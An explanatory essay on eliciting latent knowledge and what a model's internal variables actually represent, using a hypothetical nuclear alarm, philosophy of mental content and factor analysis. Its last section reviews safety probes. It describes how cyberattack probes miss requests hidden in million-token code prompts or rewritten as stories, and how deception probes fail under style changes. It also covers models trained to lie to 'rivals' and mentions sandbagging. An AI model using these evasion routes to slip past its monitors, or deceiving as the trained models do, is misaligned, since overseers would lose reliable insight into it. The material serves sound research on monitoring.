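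"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalizing reporters for relying on results that come late in the predictor's computation, since the finished footage comes last. In its counterexample, a robber rigs the camera before deciding whether to steal the diamond. The predictor can then work out that people will believe the diamond is safe before it works out whether that is true, so the penalty may favor a reporter that gives what people will believe over one that gives the truth. Each of the other penalties in the paper also had a plausible counterexample. These counterexamples are worst cases, so they are weak evidence of how often training would go wrong. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that some method works in every case at perhaps 50%.

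Theorem 5.1 holds for almost all environments in which the best policy depends on the circumstances and the system's answer affects the reward only directly, not through anything else the reward depends on. Records of past nights meet the second condition, but an alarm in service might not, because its warnings change what officers do and later see.

Both theorems also assume that the developers and the system share the same variables, so every question refers to a variable the system has. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that human and machine concepts might not match, leaving the system with no variable that corresponds to the question. The assumption makes the developers' task easier than it would be in reality, so dropping it gives no reason to expect labels to determine what the alarm means.

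### A latent that nobody trained

The latent in *The Moonrise Problem* forms without feedback from evaluators about nuclear war, so the theorems do not apply to how it forms. This is an advantage over a trained reporter, because mistaken verdicts cannot lead the system to develop a variable that represents what evaluators believe.

However, the developers still have to find the right variable. If they use labeled cases for this, for instance to train a probe, the ambiguity returns. Accidental matches disappear quickly if they keep only the candidate variables that match every label. Of a million unrelated yes-or-no variables, each with an even chance of matching any one label, about one would match all of 20 independent labels (1,000,000 / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.95). With 30 labels, the expected number falls to about 0.001.

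The variable for what the operators would conclude doesn't match the labels by accident, and more cases like the first five in the table would not rule it out. This is called perfect aliasing, which means that two candidate labels agree completely on the fitting data. Researchers have also created it on purpose in experiments with probes. If the labels contain a learnable mistake, the operators' variable fits them better than the variable for the event does, and the search will choose it. The same argument underlies the theorems, except that here choosing the best-fitting variable replaces training.

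Developers who look inside a model can use more than labels. They can examine which inputs a candidate depends on and how the system's predictions change when they alter the candidate's value. Theorem 5.2 does not rule out methods that use this information to prefer one candidate over another, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to provide feedback.

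### Several measurements of the same thing

Independent measurements are another way to make up for missing labels. The research group Redwood Research tested this idea on language models in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023). The paper introduces four datasets in which each example has a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a true answer. In the trusted examples, all the measurements are correct. The untrusted examples include fake positives, in which every measurement is yes although the true answer is no. A detector has to score real positives above fake ones without access to the true answers for any untrusted examples.

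Having several measurements can help in two ways. First, if a thief fools only one of two cameras, the footage will conflict, so failed attempts provide examples of what tampering looks like. Second, the measurements may agree either because the diamond is in place or because someone has fooled all of them. A model that predicts the measurements may compute them differently in these two cases, and a detector could pick up on the difference. A single yes-or-no measurement provides neither kind of clue. In November 1979, the conflict with other warning systems was a clue of the first kind.

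| Dataset | True answer to find | Measurements | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diamond in a vault | Is the diamond still there after a short Python program has run? | Shine, hardness and printed description of the vault's contents | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | Will the AI in the story reach its profit target? | GPT-4's predictions of what three audits would find | Three methods beat the baselines but stayed far from the ceiling |
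| Text properties | Does a text meet a certain condition? | Three features of a rewritten version | Two methods beat the baselines but stayed below the ceiling |
| Function correctness | Is a program correct? | Results of test cases | No method beat the baselines |

Roger and colleagues say in one passage that the four methods performed nearly as well on the diamond dataset as detectors trained on the true answers, but in another that they came nowhere near that ceiling. The best method on the stories was a probe that learned to separate trusted examples from untrusted ones with conflicting measurements. This probe relies on failed tampering leaving evidence, which happens in the diamond and story datasets but not in the other two.

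In the stories, probes trained only on the trusted examples, where every measurement was correct, had an AUROC well below 0.5 on the untrusted ones, meaning they tended to rank fake successes above real ones. This is an example of the wrong generalization that Theorem 5.2 shows can result from flawless training data.

A nuclear alarm would have less to learn from than these detectors. Fake positives made up about 2 to 13% of the training examples, depending on the dataset, so the methods could learn from them even without true labels. For the alarm, the equivalent of a fake positive is an attack that every sensor missed, which has never happened. The benchmark also did not include a system trying to evade detection. Roger and colleagues called for more realistic datasets, and Friedl and colleagues were still asking for such benchmarks three years later.

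Two later proposals change the training instead. Harris and colleagues try to use the evaluation simulator by adding a description of the evaluator to each training prompt and then, after training, asking for the answer that an ideal evaluator would reward. In one experiment, a small language model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right, and the reward partly favored agreeing with the user. The prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was. When the researchers then specified an evaluator who was not suggestible at all, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% after training without such descriptions. Three of the nine training runs failed to overcome the model's original tendency to agree.

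This is a modest test of the idea, because with the less suggestible evaluators in training, the model already received more reward for rejecting a wrong sum than for accepting it. Developers of an alarm could not provide equivalent feedback, which would have to come from evaluators who notice attacks that the displays don't show.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system, the Scientist AI, that would learn from data that distinguish "someone claimed x" from "x is true". The data would record the telephone call of November 1979 as an officer's claim that 250 missiles were on their way. Whether the missiles existed would be a separate variable, and the system would estimate its probability. Developers could then ask about the missiles without asking what anyone would say about them.

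Giving the event and the belief separate names removes one source of confusion. Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to an earlier version of this design, but the 2026 version aims at one specific set of probabilities and does not reward answers for pleasing an evaluator, so Theorem 5.2 applies less directly to it. Bengio and colleagues still describe their answer to eliciting latent knowledge as partial, because the network could contain information that never appears in its verbal statements. They also assume, without proof, that the distinction between claims and facts will carry over to subjects with few directly observed facts, of which nuclear war is an extreme case.

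## What makes an internal state stand for one thing and not for its usual companion?

Giving "an officer claimed that missiles are coming" and "missiles are coming" separate names helps only if the variables with those names stand for those two things. Philosophers have argued for decades about what makes an internal state stand for something. They distinguish the state itself, which they call the vehicle, from its content, the thing it stands for. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that machine-learning researchers use the word "feature" for both, so it can mean a direction in a network's activations or the Golden Gate Bridge. The developers of an alarm can read the vehicle's value whenever they like, but the label they give it is a claim about its content.

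Suppose a latent labeled "missile attack" was high in every simulated attack and low on ordinary days. Then the moon rises through the beams of a powerful new radar, and the latent goes high. Either it has misrepresented the moon as a missile, or it has correctly represented "a missile or the moon" and the label was wrong from the start. Both explanations fit the alarm, and the main theories of content differ on which is right.

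### Whatever usually causes it

The simplest theory is that a state stands for whatever reliably causes it, or whatever it carries information about. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) call this the least demanding of three senses in which scientists speak of representation. Any real statistical dependence is enough, so a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. This sense is common in machine learning, partly because researchers can measure the dependence.

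The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in the 1980s that causes alone can't determine what an internal state represents. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain his argument with a brain state that is caused by seeing a dog and sometimes by seeing a horse in poor light. If the state stands for whatever causes it, it stands for "a dog, or a horse in poor light", and a person who takes the horse for a dog has made no mistake. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because the content becomes a list joined by "or". A second problem is that the dog, the light it reflects and the image on the retina all correlate with the brain state, so correlation alone can't determine that the state represents the dog.

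On this theory, the moonrise latent is correct. Missiles and the moon both raise it, so it stands for "missile or moon", or for the strong echo that both produce. No false alarm could count as an error in the latent, since each new cause would become part of what it stands for.

Fodor's own solution, asymmetric dependence, dates to 1987 and was refined in 1990, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*. Roughly, a state means "dog" if dogs would still cause it even if horses did not, but horses would not cause it unless dogs did. At Thule, engineers later kept the moon's echoes out of the computer while still letting it detect missiles, so the missiles' effect on the alarm did not depend on the moon's. The moon's effect did not depend on the missiles' either, because the moon would still have set off the alarm if the Soviet Union had given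 its missiles a coating that absorbed radar. Both effects depended on the fact that strong echoes set off the alarm, so by Fodor's test the alarm stood for strong echoes and was correct when the moon set it off.

Suppose a system has more varied records, so that missiles can raise its latent through satellite images and intercepted messages as well as radar echoes. Suppose also that echoes raise the latent only because the system uses them as evidence of missiles. If the system stopped using echoes this way, an echo from the moon would no longer raise the latent, but missiles still could, through the images. This latent would stand for missiles, and its response to the moon would be an error.

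### What the state is for

Teleological theories add the idea of a function. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, most supporters of these theories think a thing's function is what natural selection, or a similar natural process, selected it for. A heart that stops still has the function of pumping blood, even though it is failing to do so. In the same way, a state can have the function of indicating dogs and fail when a horse triggers it. The best-known versions come from Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander, David Papineau and Nicholas Shea.

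A standard example is a frog that snaps at any small dark thing moving past it, including pellets an experimenter throws. The cells in its visual system that fire before it snaps could stand for flies, for food or for small dark moving things. In the ponds where frogs evolved, nearly every small dark moving thing was a fly, and flies were food. The frogs that snapped at small dark moving things were therefore the same frogs that caught food, so selection could not have favored one description over the others.

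Millikan works out what a signal means by looking at the parts of the animal that use it. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when it brought in food, so on her view the signal means food, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made an error. Papineau also ties content to the conditions under which the resulting behavior succeeds. Neander looks at what the cells respond to, and concludes that they correctly indicate something small, dark and moving, even if the frog then swallows a pellet. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* describes the same choice for neurons that detect prey, whose activity might represent prey, a flying insect, a small target or a black dot. According to PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content*, the main objection to such theories is that if functions are not determinate, contents aren't either.

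We cannot tell what the latent responds to from the alarm's design. The developers connected the latent to a siren to warn of a nuclear exchange, so that is the alarm's function, and sounding at moonrise is a failure. But they could have connected the siren to any variable in the system and given the alarm the same function.

The latent came from training for prediction, which keeps whatever reduces the error in the predicted records. Suppose that, in the training data, every missile test produced a certain kind of echo and nothing else did. A latent for missiles and a latent for that kind of echo would have led to the same predictions, so training could have kept either. The frog presents a similar problem, but a fly feeds the frog and a pellet doesn't, whereas training counts a correctly predicted echo as a success whatever caused it.

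Later records can partly make up for this. If a high latent value leads the system to predict impacts, a moonrise will make it predict impacts that don't follow. On Millikan's theory, the latent's response to the moon is then an error. The same is true on Shea's theory if the system learns from such failures. This works only if the companion has at least once left records that differ from the event's.

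The label "a nuclear exchange has been initiated" poses a harder problem. Training can select a latent for detecting something only if detecting it has reduced error in actual cases, and no latent has ever reduced error by detecting a present-day nuclear exchange. On a strict reading, the latent's function can concern only what was in the data, such as missile tests, exercises, crises and writing about nuclear war. But people understand the phrase without having lived through a nuclear exchange, because they build the idea from parts they know, such as missiles, warheads and retaliation. A network might do the same, but its developers would have to show that the latent is built from those parts.

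Basing content on history has another odd result. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing an exact copy of a living man. On the classical theories, the copy's thoughts would have no content, because evolution did not shape them. According to Landau and Keren, Shea answers that the copy has no settled content at first but acquires it by learning from success and failure. On this account, artificial networks can have content too. But if chance produced an exact copy of a trained alarm network, only the trained one would stand for anything, even though both would sound under exactly the same conditions and an operator would have no reason to prefer the trained one.

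### Its place in a map or a computation

Other theories explain what an internal state stands for by its relations to other internal states. A map stands for a city because the distances between its marks match the distances between places. Williams and colleagues mention several philosophers, among them Robert Cummins and Shea, who have explained content by structural correspondence of this kind. A latent would stand for a missile attack if its links to the system's other states matched the links between an attack and other events, with a launch before, a flight of perhaps half an hour, and impacts and retaliation after. Moonrise has different links, since it comes about 50 minutes later each day and no impacts follow. On this view, the latent still stands for an attack when it is high at moonrise, so the high value is an error.

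However, the same structure can match more than one thing. A realistic exercise has the same sequence of launches, flights and impacts as an attack, because its designers copied that sequence. If structure alone determined what a latent stands for, a latent that stands for attacks would stand equally well for exercises like the one that appeared on NORAD's displays in 1979.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, hold that what a state represents depends on its role in a computation. Their main example is a puzzle with two pairs of pictures, such as two shapes and two faces. The task is to tell whether the relation in the first pair, same or different, also holds in the second. A simple program has one variable for whether the shapes match, one for whether the facial expressions match, and an output that compares the two. A neural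 network implements this program if some mapping connects its activations to these variables so that changing a variable in the program has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

The part of the network that corresponds to the second variable then stands for "same expression", provided it meets three criteria that Harding proposed in earlier work: it carries information about whether the expressions match, the network uses that information for the task, and that part of the network can be wrong. If both faces are smiling and an experimenter sets the variable to "different", the output will normally be wrong too.

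Suppose the network treats one particular mismatched pair as a match. The program above still describes the network well, with one error, but a program whose variable means "same, or this one odd pair" describes it perfectly. The disjunction problem offers the same choice, because the latent could represent "missile" and be wrong at moonrise, or represent "missile or moon" and be correct. Geiger and colleagues' strict definition favors the perfect fit, so the latent would represent "missile or moon" and be correct at moonrise. They note that one might still prefer the description with the error, because it is simpler and because the larger system may treat the odd result as a mistake and correct it. The system in *The Moonrise Problem* keeps learning while in use, so the second reason could apply to it.

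This theory is of limited use for an alarm because it takes the contents of the inputs and outputs as given, and much of the dispute is about whether a radar input stands for an echo or for an object. The theory also needs some restriction on the mappings between network and algorithm. Geiger and colleagues discuss a 2025 theorem by Sutter and colleagues, which shows that under mild conditions, if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex, every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it. A powerful enough search for a "nuclear exchange" variable could therefore succeed in a network that has no such variable in any useful sense.

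Geiger and colleagues accept this result but argue that some such mappings explain nothing. They say a good explanation predicts what a system will do with new inputs. If a child can solve the puzzle with faces but not with arrows, despite knowing up from down, the child's internal state never stood for sameness in general. Likewise, which description of the moonrise latent is better would depend on cases that nobody has tried yet.

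### Four standards for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) address the narrower question of when a state inside a language model counts as the model's belief that a sentence is true. They propose four standards, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree. The last column of the table adapts these standards to a latent for a single event.

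| Standard | What it requires | What developers could check in an alarm latent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Readings are mostly right where the model should know the answer and people know it too | Quiet days and past false alarms, but no attack |
| Coherence | Readings obey logic and probability, and rewording a sentence doesn't change them | Whether the probabilities of "an exchange has begun" and "no exchange has begun" add up to 1 |
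| Uniformity | One way of decoding the state works across subjects | Whether the same method separates real from falsely reported storms, earthquakes and air raids |
| Use | The model relies on the state as one would rely on a belief | Whether changing the latent changes the system's predictions as an attack would |

Accuracy alone is a weak test of whether a probe detects truth, because the test has to use sentences whose truth is settled, and many other properties coincide with truth on such sentences, such as being true and easy to verify online, or true and believed by most Westerners. Herrmann and Levinstein found a simpler one in work by Azaria and Mitchell, whose probes had separated true from false sentences very well. Their data contained sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" but none like "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, adding negated sentences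 reduced accuracy from over 80% to between 40 and 60%, even when the probes had trained on some other negated sentences. Negations were easy to deal with once noticed, but Herrmann and Levinstein expect other coinciding properties to be harder to remove.

People can test a variable for coherence without knowing the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it must be either even or odd. Developers could therefore test an alarm latent for coherence without a single example of an attack. But a variable for what most Westerners believe, or for what a competent officer believes, would also be roughly coherent.

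Uniformity would help an alarm most. If one direction in the activations separated real events from false reports across many subjects where people can check the answer, developers would have some reason to trust it on subjects where they can't, such as nuclear war. Herrmann and Levinstein cite some weak evidence against such a direction in language models. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction for truth seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

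The fourth standard, use, requires experiments that change the latent and observe the effect, but the system would also use its variable for the officers' beliefs. So an alarm latent could do well on coherence, and perhaps on uniformity and use, while developers could check its accuracy only when there was no attack. Even a latent that met all four standards would be a belief that could be false. For example, the moon could still set off a latent that does stand for missiles.

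### Names in factor analysis

Statisticians faced a version of this problem long before neural networks. In factor analysis, a researcher explains the correlations among many observed scores by a few latent variables, called factors, and names each factor after the scores that go with it. In 1904 Charles Spearman explained the correlations among mental test scores by a single factor, general intelligence. According to *Network Psychometrics* (2016), the long debate that followed centered on whether such variables refer to anything outside the model.

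Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the correlations between test scores attributed to a general factor can arise without one, as *A Contemporary Overview of Probabilistic Latent Variable Models* (2017) recounts. In his model, each test draws on many small independent causes, and two tests correlate because they share some of them. If two tests each draw equally on 50 causes and have 25 in common, their correlation is 0.5. A latent that developers name "nuclear crisis" could likewise summarize many overlapping causes, such as military exercises, elections and news cycles, with no single event behind them.

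*Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (Stern, 2013) reprints a 1984 passage in which the statistician Brian Everitt criticized investigators who name a factor and then imply that it has a reality of its own. He wrote that "latent variables will never be anything more than is contained in the observed variables". Calling what certain tests have in common "verbal ability" is only shorthand for their correlations. Everitt still found latent variables useful, as long as scientists remember that they usually can't prove that a latent variable matches a theoretical concept.

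This is too strict as a general rule. A storm is more than a correlation between a barometer and a logbook, and anyone at the marina can go outside to check for one. But the rule does suit the alarm, because nobody can check its latent variable this way.

A good model fit doesn't remove doubt about what a factor represents. *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation* (2020) points out that a single factor can fit a set of indicators even if the indicators have causal effects and the factor has none. It develops a test that can reject a causal interpretation of the factor, but a factor that passes may still be mislabeled.

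Automatic naming has the same limit. *How Causality Bridges the Semantic Gap* (2026) tests a method that names unnamed variables, including some in vehicle recordings. On a straight drive, the speed channels were perfectly aliased, with a correlation of 1.00, and the method gave two of the three unnamed ones the same name. A car's inner and outer wheels move at different speeds on a bend, but no method can find that difference in a recording without bends.

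### Two latents that fit the same data

Even when the model is fully known, the data may not determine the latent variable. The simplest case is a model with several factors. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) explains that rotating the factors in the standard linear model, which replaces them with mixtures of each other, gives another model with exactly the same likelihood. For example, a model with one factor for radar activity and one for war talk would fit no better than a model whose factors are their sum and difference, suitably scaled.

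Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation*, studies a problem that remains after researchers have ruled out rotations. The marina's three daily records can illustrate it. Suppose each record is scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, with higher values meaning stormier, and any two records have a correlation of 0.25. One latent with variance 1 can explain these correlations if its own correlation with each record is 0.5, because 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

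The best estimate of the latent is then the average of the three records, m, which has a variance of 0.5. Now take any quantity s that is independent of the records and also has a variance of 0.5, and define two latents:

A = m + s and B = m − s.

A and B both have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with each record, so each fully explains the correlations among the records. But their covariance is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so they are uncorrelated. On a day when m is 0.6 and s is 0.8, A is 1.4 and B is −0.2. If the manager should warn the boats whenever the true latent is above 1, a warning is needed that day if the true latent is A but not if it is B, and the manager can't tell from the records which it is.

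A network can compute its activations only from its inputs, so they are like m and unlike A or B. Because m has a correlation of 0.71 with both A and B, the same activation estimates two unrelated things equally well.

By Peeters's general formula, two latents that fit the model can have a correlation as low as 2ρ² − 1, where ρ² is the share of the latent's variance that the records determine. The table shows the results for records that each have a correlation of 0.5 with the latent, as in the example.

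| Number of records | Share of the latent's variance they determine | Lowest correlation between two latents that fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 50% | 0 |
| 9 | 75% | 0.50 |
| 27 | 90% | 0.80 |
| 57 | 95% | 0.90 |
| 297 | 99% | 0.98 |

Some statisticians reply that this is only ordinary uncertainty about an unobserved quantity, and that researchers should report it as such. Peeters agrees that they should report it, but argues that reporting it doesn't make the latent any more determinate. More records do, but he proves that the gap closes completely only as their number grows without limit, provided that the new records keep carrying some minimum of information about the latent. Another proposed remedy is to accept only natural latents, which one can recover from each record alone.

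This kind of indeterminacy might be small in a world-scale system because it has an enormous number of records. But more records only help determine the value of whatever they have in common, not what it represents. A thousand more newspapers would determine very precisely how much people are talking about nuclear war, but we could still mistake that for the risk of war. Peeters warns against the "nominal fallacy" of thinking that a name explains a factor or shows that it exists. In his view, a successful model justifies belief in the latent whether or not anyone can describe it in words: "if it works, it works." That may be enough for satellite imaging, one of his examples, but people can't make much use of a warning without knowing what it is about.

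### Does an operator need a theory of meaning?

An engineer might take Peeters's slogan further and say that the debate is irrelevant. A smoke detector responds to particles in the air, and nobody asks whether it represents fire or "fire or burnt toast". People trust it because it goes off in fires and doesn't go off too often otherwise. On this view, operators only need a latent to correlate reliably with the event in the conditions of use. Baker and colleagues' survey partly supports this view, since it treats the undemanding sense of representation as a legitimate tool for projects that need no more.

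Much of this is right. Correct content isn't enough for a good alarm, because a latent that stands for missiles can still misfire. It isn't necessary either. A sensor for the flash of a nuclear explosion detects a proxy, but physics ties the flash so closely to the explosion that the sensor could be very reliable, though it couldn't warn of the first launch. The theories also differ on the moonrise, but the operators would see the same thing that night whichever theory is correct. And engineers can simply count false alarms on ordinary nights.

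Smoke detectors have been tested in many real and staged fires. But for a nuclear alarm, the most important of "the conditions of use" is an attack, and no one has observed the latent during one. Operators therefore need a reason to expect the latent to go high in an attack, and that reason has to include whether it depends on missiles or on the officers' belief in them. Operators can do without the word "meaning", but they still have to find out what the latent would do if an attack occurred without its usual companion, the officers' belief.

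## What have internal monitors with safety labels turned out to measure?

AI companies already attach labels such as "cyberattack request" or "desperation" to patterns of activations inside language models, and sometimes act on the readings. Researchers can test these monitors in a way they can't test a nuclear alarm, by finding cases where only one of two things is present: the labeled property or something that usually accompanies it.

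### Google's probes for cyberattack requests

Google DeepMind has deployed probes in public versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with hacking. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company developed them for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Having a second language model read every request might double the cost of the service. A probe adds very little to the cost because it uses activations that Gemini already computes when it reads a request.

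A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers computes a list of activations for each token. The probe uses the lists from one layer near the middle. The simplest design multiplies each list by a fixed set of weights, like the storm probe at the marina, and averages the results:

score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n,

where n is the number of tokens, xⱼ is the list of activations for token j, w is the list of weights, and w·xⱼ is the weighted sum for that token. If a request scores above a threshold, the system treats it as an attack.

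Averaging token scores fails on long inputs. Suppose that each of the 20 tokens in a hacking request scores 10, each token of ordinary code scores −1, and the threshold is 0. The request alone averages 10. Adding 180 tokens of code lowers the average to 0.1, just above the threshold. With 900,000 tokens of code instead, the average is −0.9998, almost the same as for the code alone.

Gemini accepts about a million tokens, so Kramár and colleagues hid harmful requests in very long prompts full of code. The averaging probe missed 99.13% of these requests, and an attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, missed 87.88%. Both were trained only on short inputs. A short input that contains an attack request usually consists mostly of that request, and the averaging probe had learned to detect something closer to "consists mostly of an attack request" than "contains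 an attack request".

Using the highest score in the input instead of the average prevents harmless text from canceling out a harmful request, but among a million tokens, a few are likely to score high by accident. One probe of this type caught every attack in the long inputs but also flagged 82.14% of ordinary long inputs. The design selected for further experiments computes a weighted average for every run of ten neighboring tokens and uses the highest of these averages. It missed 3.03% of the attacks and flagged 1.23% of ordinary long inputs. An attention probe trained directly on long inputs did slightly better, missing 1.34% and flagging 1.17%, but it cost 22 times as much to train.

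The researchers also tested whether the probes detected only the subject of hacking. Cybersecurity experts compiled harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as asking how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. The selected probe flagged 6.71% of these, compared with 0.7% of ordinary short requests and 91.42% of short attacks. A probe that detected only the subject would have flagged most of the harmless lookalikes too, so the label is roughly right for plainly worded requests. It is less accurate for disguised attacks, since the probe missed 26.25% of conversations that began innocently and became malicious over several turns, and 42.46% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories.

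Kramár and colleagues get the lowest error rates from a cascade, which combines a probe with a language model by means of two thresholds. If the probe's score is below the lower threshold, the request goes through. If it is above the upper one, the system flags the request. In between, the language model reads the request and decides. With the language model deciding about 8% of cases, the cascade made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of error are wide. A cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash cost about a fiftieth as much as using Flash for everything. (The paper also states that one version of the probe beats all the language models by itself. Its own results don't support this, since they give a weighted error of 2.50% for that probe and 2.04% for Flash.)

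A cascade helps only when the probe's score is close to the threshold. In the example with 900,000 tokens of code, the score is far below it, so the request would probably never reach the language model. A nuclear alarm that referred borderline cases to a second system would have the same weakness if its latent stayed low during an attack.

### A truth probe that tracked the expected answer

People can check the label on a Gemini probe by reading the request. A label such as "the model has computed that this is true" is harder to check, and is closer to the label on the nuclear alarm. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) deliberately created perfect aliasing to find out how such a label can go wrong.

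In each trial, the prompt tells a language model a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user then claims to be the model's ally or its rival and asks for the value. The model is supposed to give an ally the true value and a rival the other one. It replies with one of two letters, whose meanings change from trial to trial.

Fitting a probe to the truth labels on ally trials alone produces the same probe as fitting it to the prescribed answers, because the two sets of labels are identical on those trials. The ally trials are like the alarm's five training cases in which the operators' conclusion always matched the event. On rival trials the labels are opposites, so whenever the probe ranks a pair of trials correctly for truth, it ranks that pair wrongly for the prescribed answer. The two AUROCs therefore add up to 1.

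Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small open model from Google, with rewards for telling allies the truth and lying to rivals, until it lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, a probe fitted on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials over three training runs. The same probe would have scored 0.994 if it had been tested on the answer the model was trained to give. A probe fitted on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 for truth on the same activations. A developer who saw only the first result might have concluded that training had removed the truth from the model's activations or taught the model to hide it.

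The table gives the results for this model and some others. "Rewarded" models learned to lie by being rewarded for it, and "instructed" models were told to lie in the prompt.

| Model | False answers to rivals | AUROC for truth, ally-fitted probe | AUROC for truth, mixed-fitted probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, rewarded | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
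| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, but gave all rivals the same answer | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded, but gave all rivals the same answer | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

In the last two rows, the ally-fitted probe tracked the truth fairly well, so perfect aliasing doesn't always lead a probe to the wrong label.

The comparison is confounded because the mixed-fitted probe trained on about 700 examples and the ally-fitted one on about 350. The extra examples were rival trials labeled with the truth. Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal amounts of data, so the experiment shows that the truth was recoverable but not how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. But more data alone seems unlikely to explain the improvement, because any number of additional ally trials would have fitted both labels equally well.

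The prompt also states the bit, so the mixed-fitted probe may just detect a leftover copy of the input. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. In a Gemma model instructed to lie, the probe was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. This is evidence that the probe can detect something the model has worked out. However, Jayabahu could not get any model to lie reliably in this version. There is also little sign that the main Gemma model uses what the probe detects. When Jayabahu changed that model's activations along the mixed-fitted direction, at most 2 answers in 1,000 became truthful.

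In another experiment, Jayabahu told Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals, using 15 different wordings. One probe, fitted under a reference wording and kept unchanged, had AUROCs for truth between 0.875 and 1.000 under the other 14. Probes refitted for each wording ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. Under one wording, the unchanged and refitted probes both classified every test trial with an ally correctly, but on the same rival trials the unchanged probe's AUROC was 0.986 and the refitted probe's was 0.080. A developer with only ally data would have had no reason to prefer either probe. Unchanged probes are not always better, however. When Jayabahu applied a probe from the stated-bit task to the task with the queues, its AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while a refitted probe reached 1.000.

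### Deception probes that detected the instruction to deceive

The experimenter chose the aliasing in the ally and rival game, but *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found something similar in a standard way of building deception detectors. Kumar asked Google's Gemma 3 models 1,000 factual questions, both with an instruction to answer honestly and with an instruction to answer falsely. The models came in four sizes, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. At every size, probes fitted on the activations at the end of the answers separated the two groups with an AUROC of at least 0.998.

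The models did not always lie when told to, and may have answered correctly in 29 to 41% of the cases labeled deceptive. The probes still distinguished these correct answers from honest ones almost perfectly, which they should have had trouble doing if they detected false answers. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was 0.998 when the model had answered correctly despite the instruction and 1.000 when it had lied. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.999 and 0.998.

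Kumar concludes that the probes detect the state a model is in when it has been instructed to deceive, whether or not it then deceives. That state might include something like an intention to deceive, which would be worth monitoring, or it might consist only of traces of the instruction. An equivalent warning system would sound an alarm whenever the staff prepare for an attack.

Kumar was able to rule out one other proxy, the model's uncertainty about the next word. A model might be less certain when it lies, so the probes could have been measuring that uncertainty. But when Kumar removed the part of the signal that uncertainty could explain, the AUROC fell by at most 0.004.

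The probes also transferred badly between kinds of deception. In the largest model, the probe fitted on instructed lies scored 0.460 on deception in role-play. On MASK, the benchmark of false answers under pressure, it scored 0.147, much worse than guessing. But in the 4-billion-parameter model, a probe fitted on role-play scored 0.874 on instructed lies and 0.854 on MASK.

Finally, Kumar told the models to answer in different styles, such as those of a pirate, a poet or a robot. Across eight styles, the largest model's probe had a mean AUROC of 0.485, no better than guessing. Kumar then added examples in four of the styles to the probes' training data and tested the new probes on the other four. The mean AUROC was 0.983 for the largest model and 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter one. Kumar takes this to mean that the earlier failure came from narrow training data and that varied data can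 fix it.

Most of the recovery seems to have come with a change of layer rather than with the varied data. For the second experiment, Kumar chose a different layer of the largest model. At that layer, a probe trained without the added styles already scored 0.921 on the four unseen styles, compared with 0.485 at the old layer. Adding the styles raised the score to 0.983. Both layers gave nearly perfect scores on ordinary answers, so a developer could not have used those scores to choose between them.

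In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) offer a partial explanation of why deception probes transfer so badly. They fitted a probe on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on three other datasets, where its AUROC was 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606. Then they restricted the probe to 8 to 15 directions in the activations, chosen using labeled examples from the new dataset. This raised the AUROC by more than 0.2 in the two weaker cases. The activations already contained a more general sign of deception, but the original probe had relied more on features specific to the role-play.

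Developers of a nuclear alarm could not choose directions this way because it requires labels from the new dataset. Yoo and Skapars also tried a method that works without them. A language model read examples for each direction, described what the direction seemed to represent, and rated how likely it was to generalize. Using only the top-rated directions closed 78% of the gap on a dataset about insider trading, but 25% on one about sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

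### Emotions or situations?

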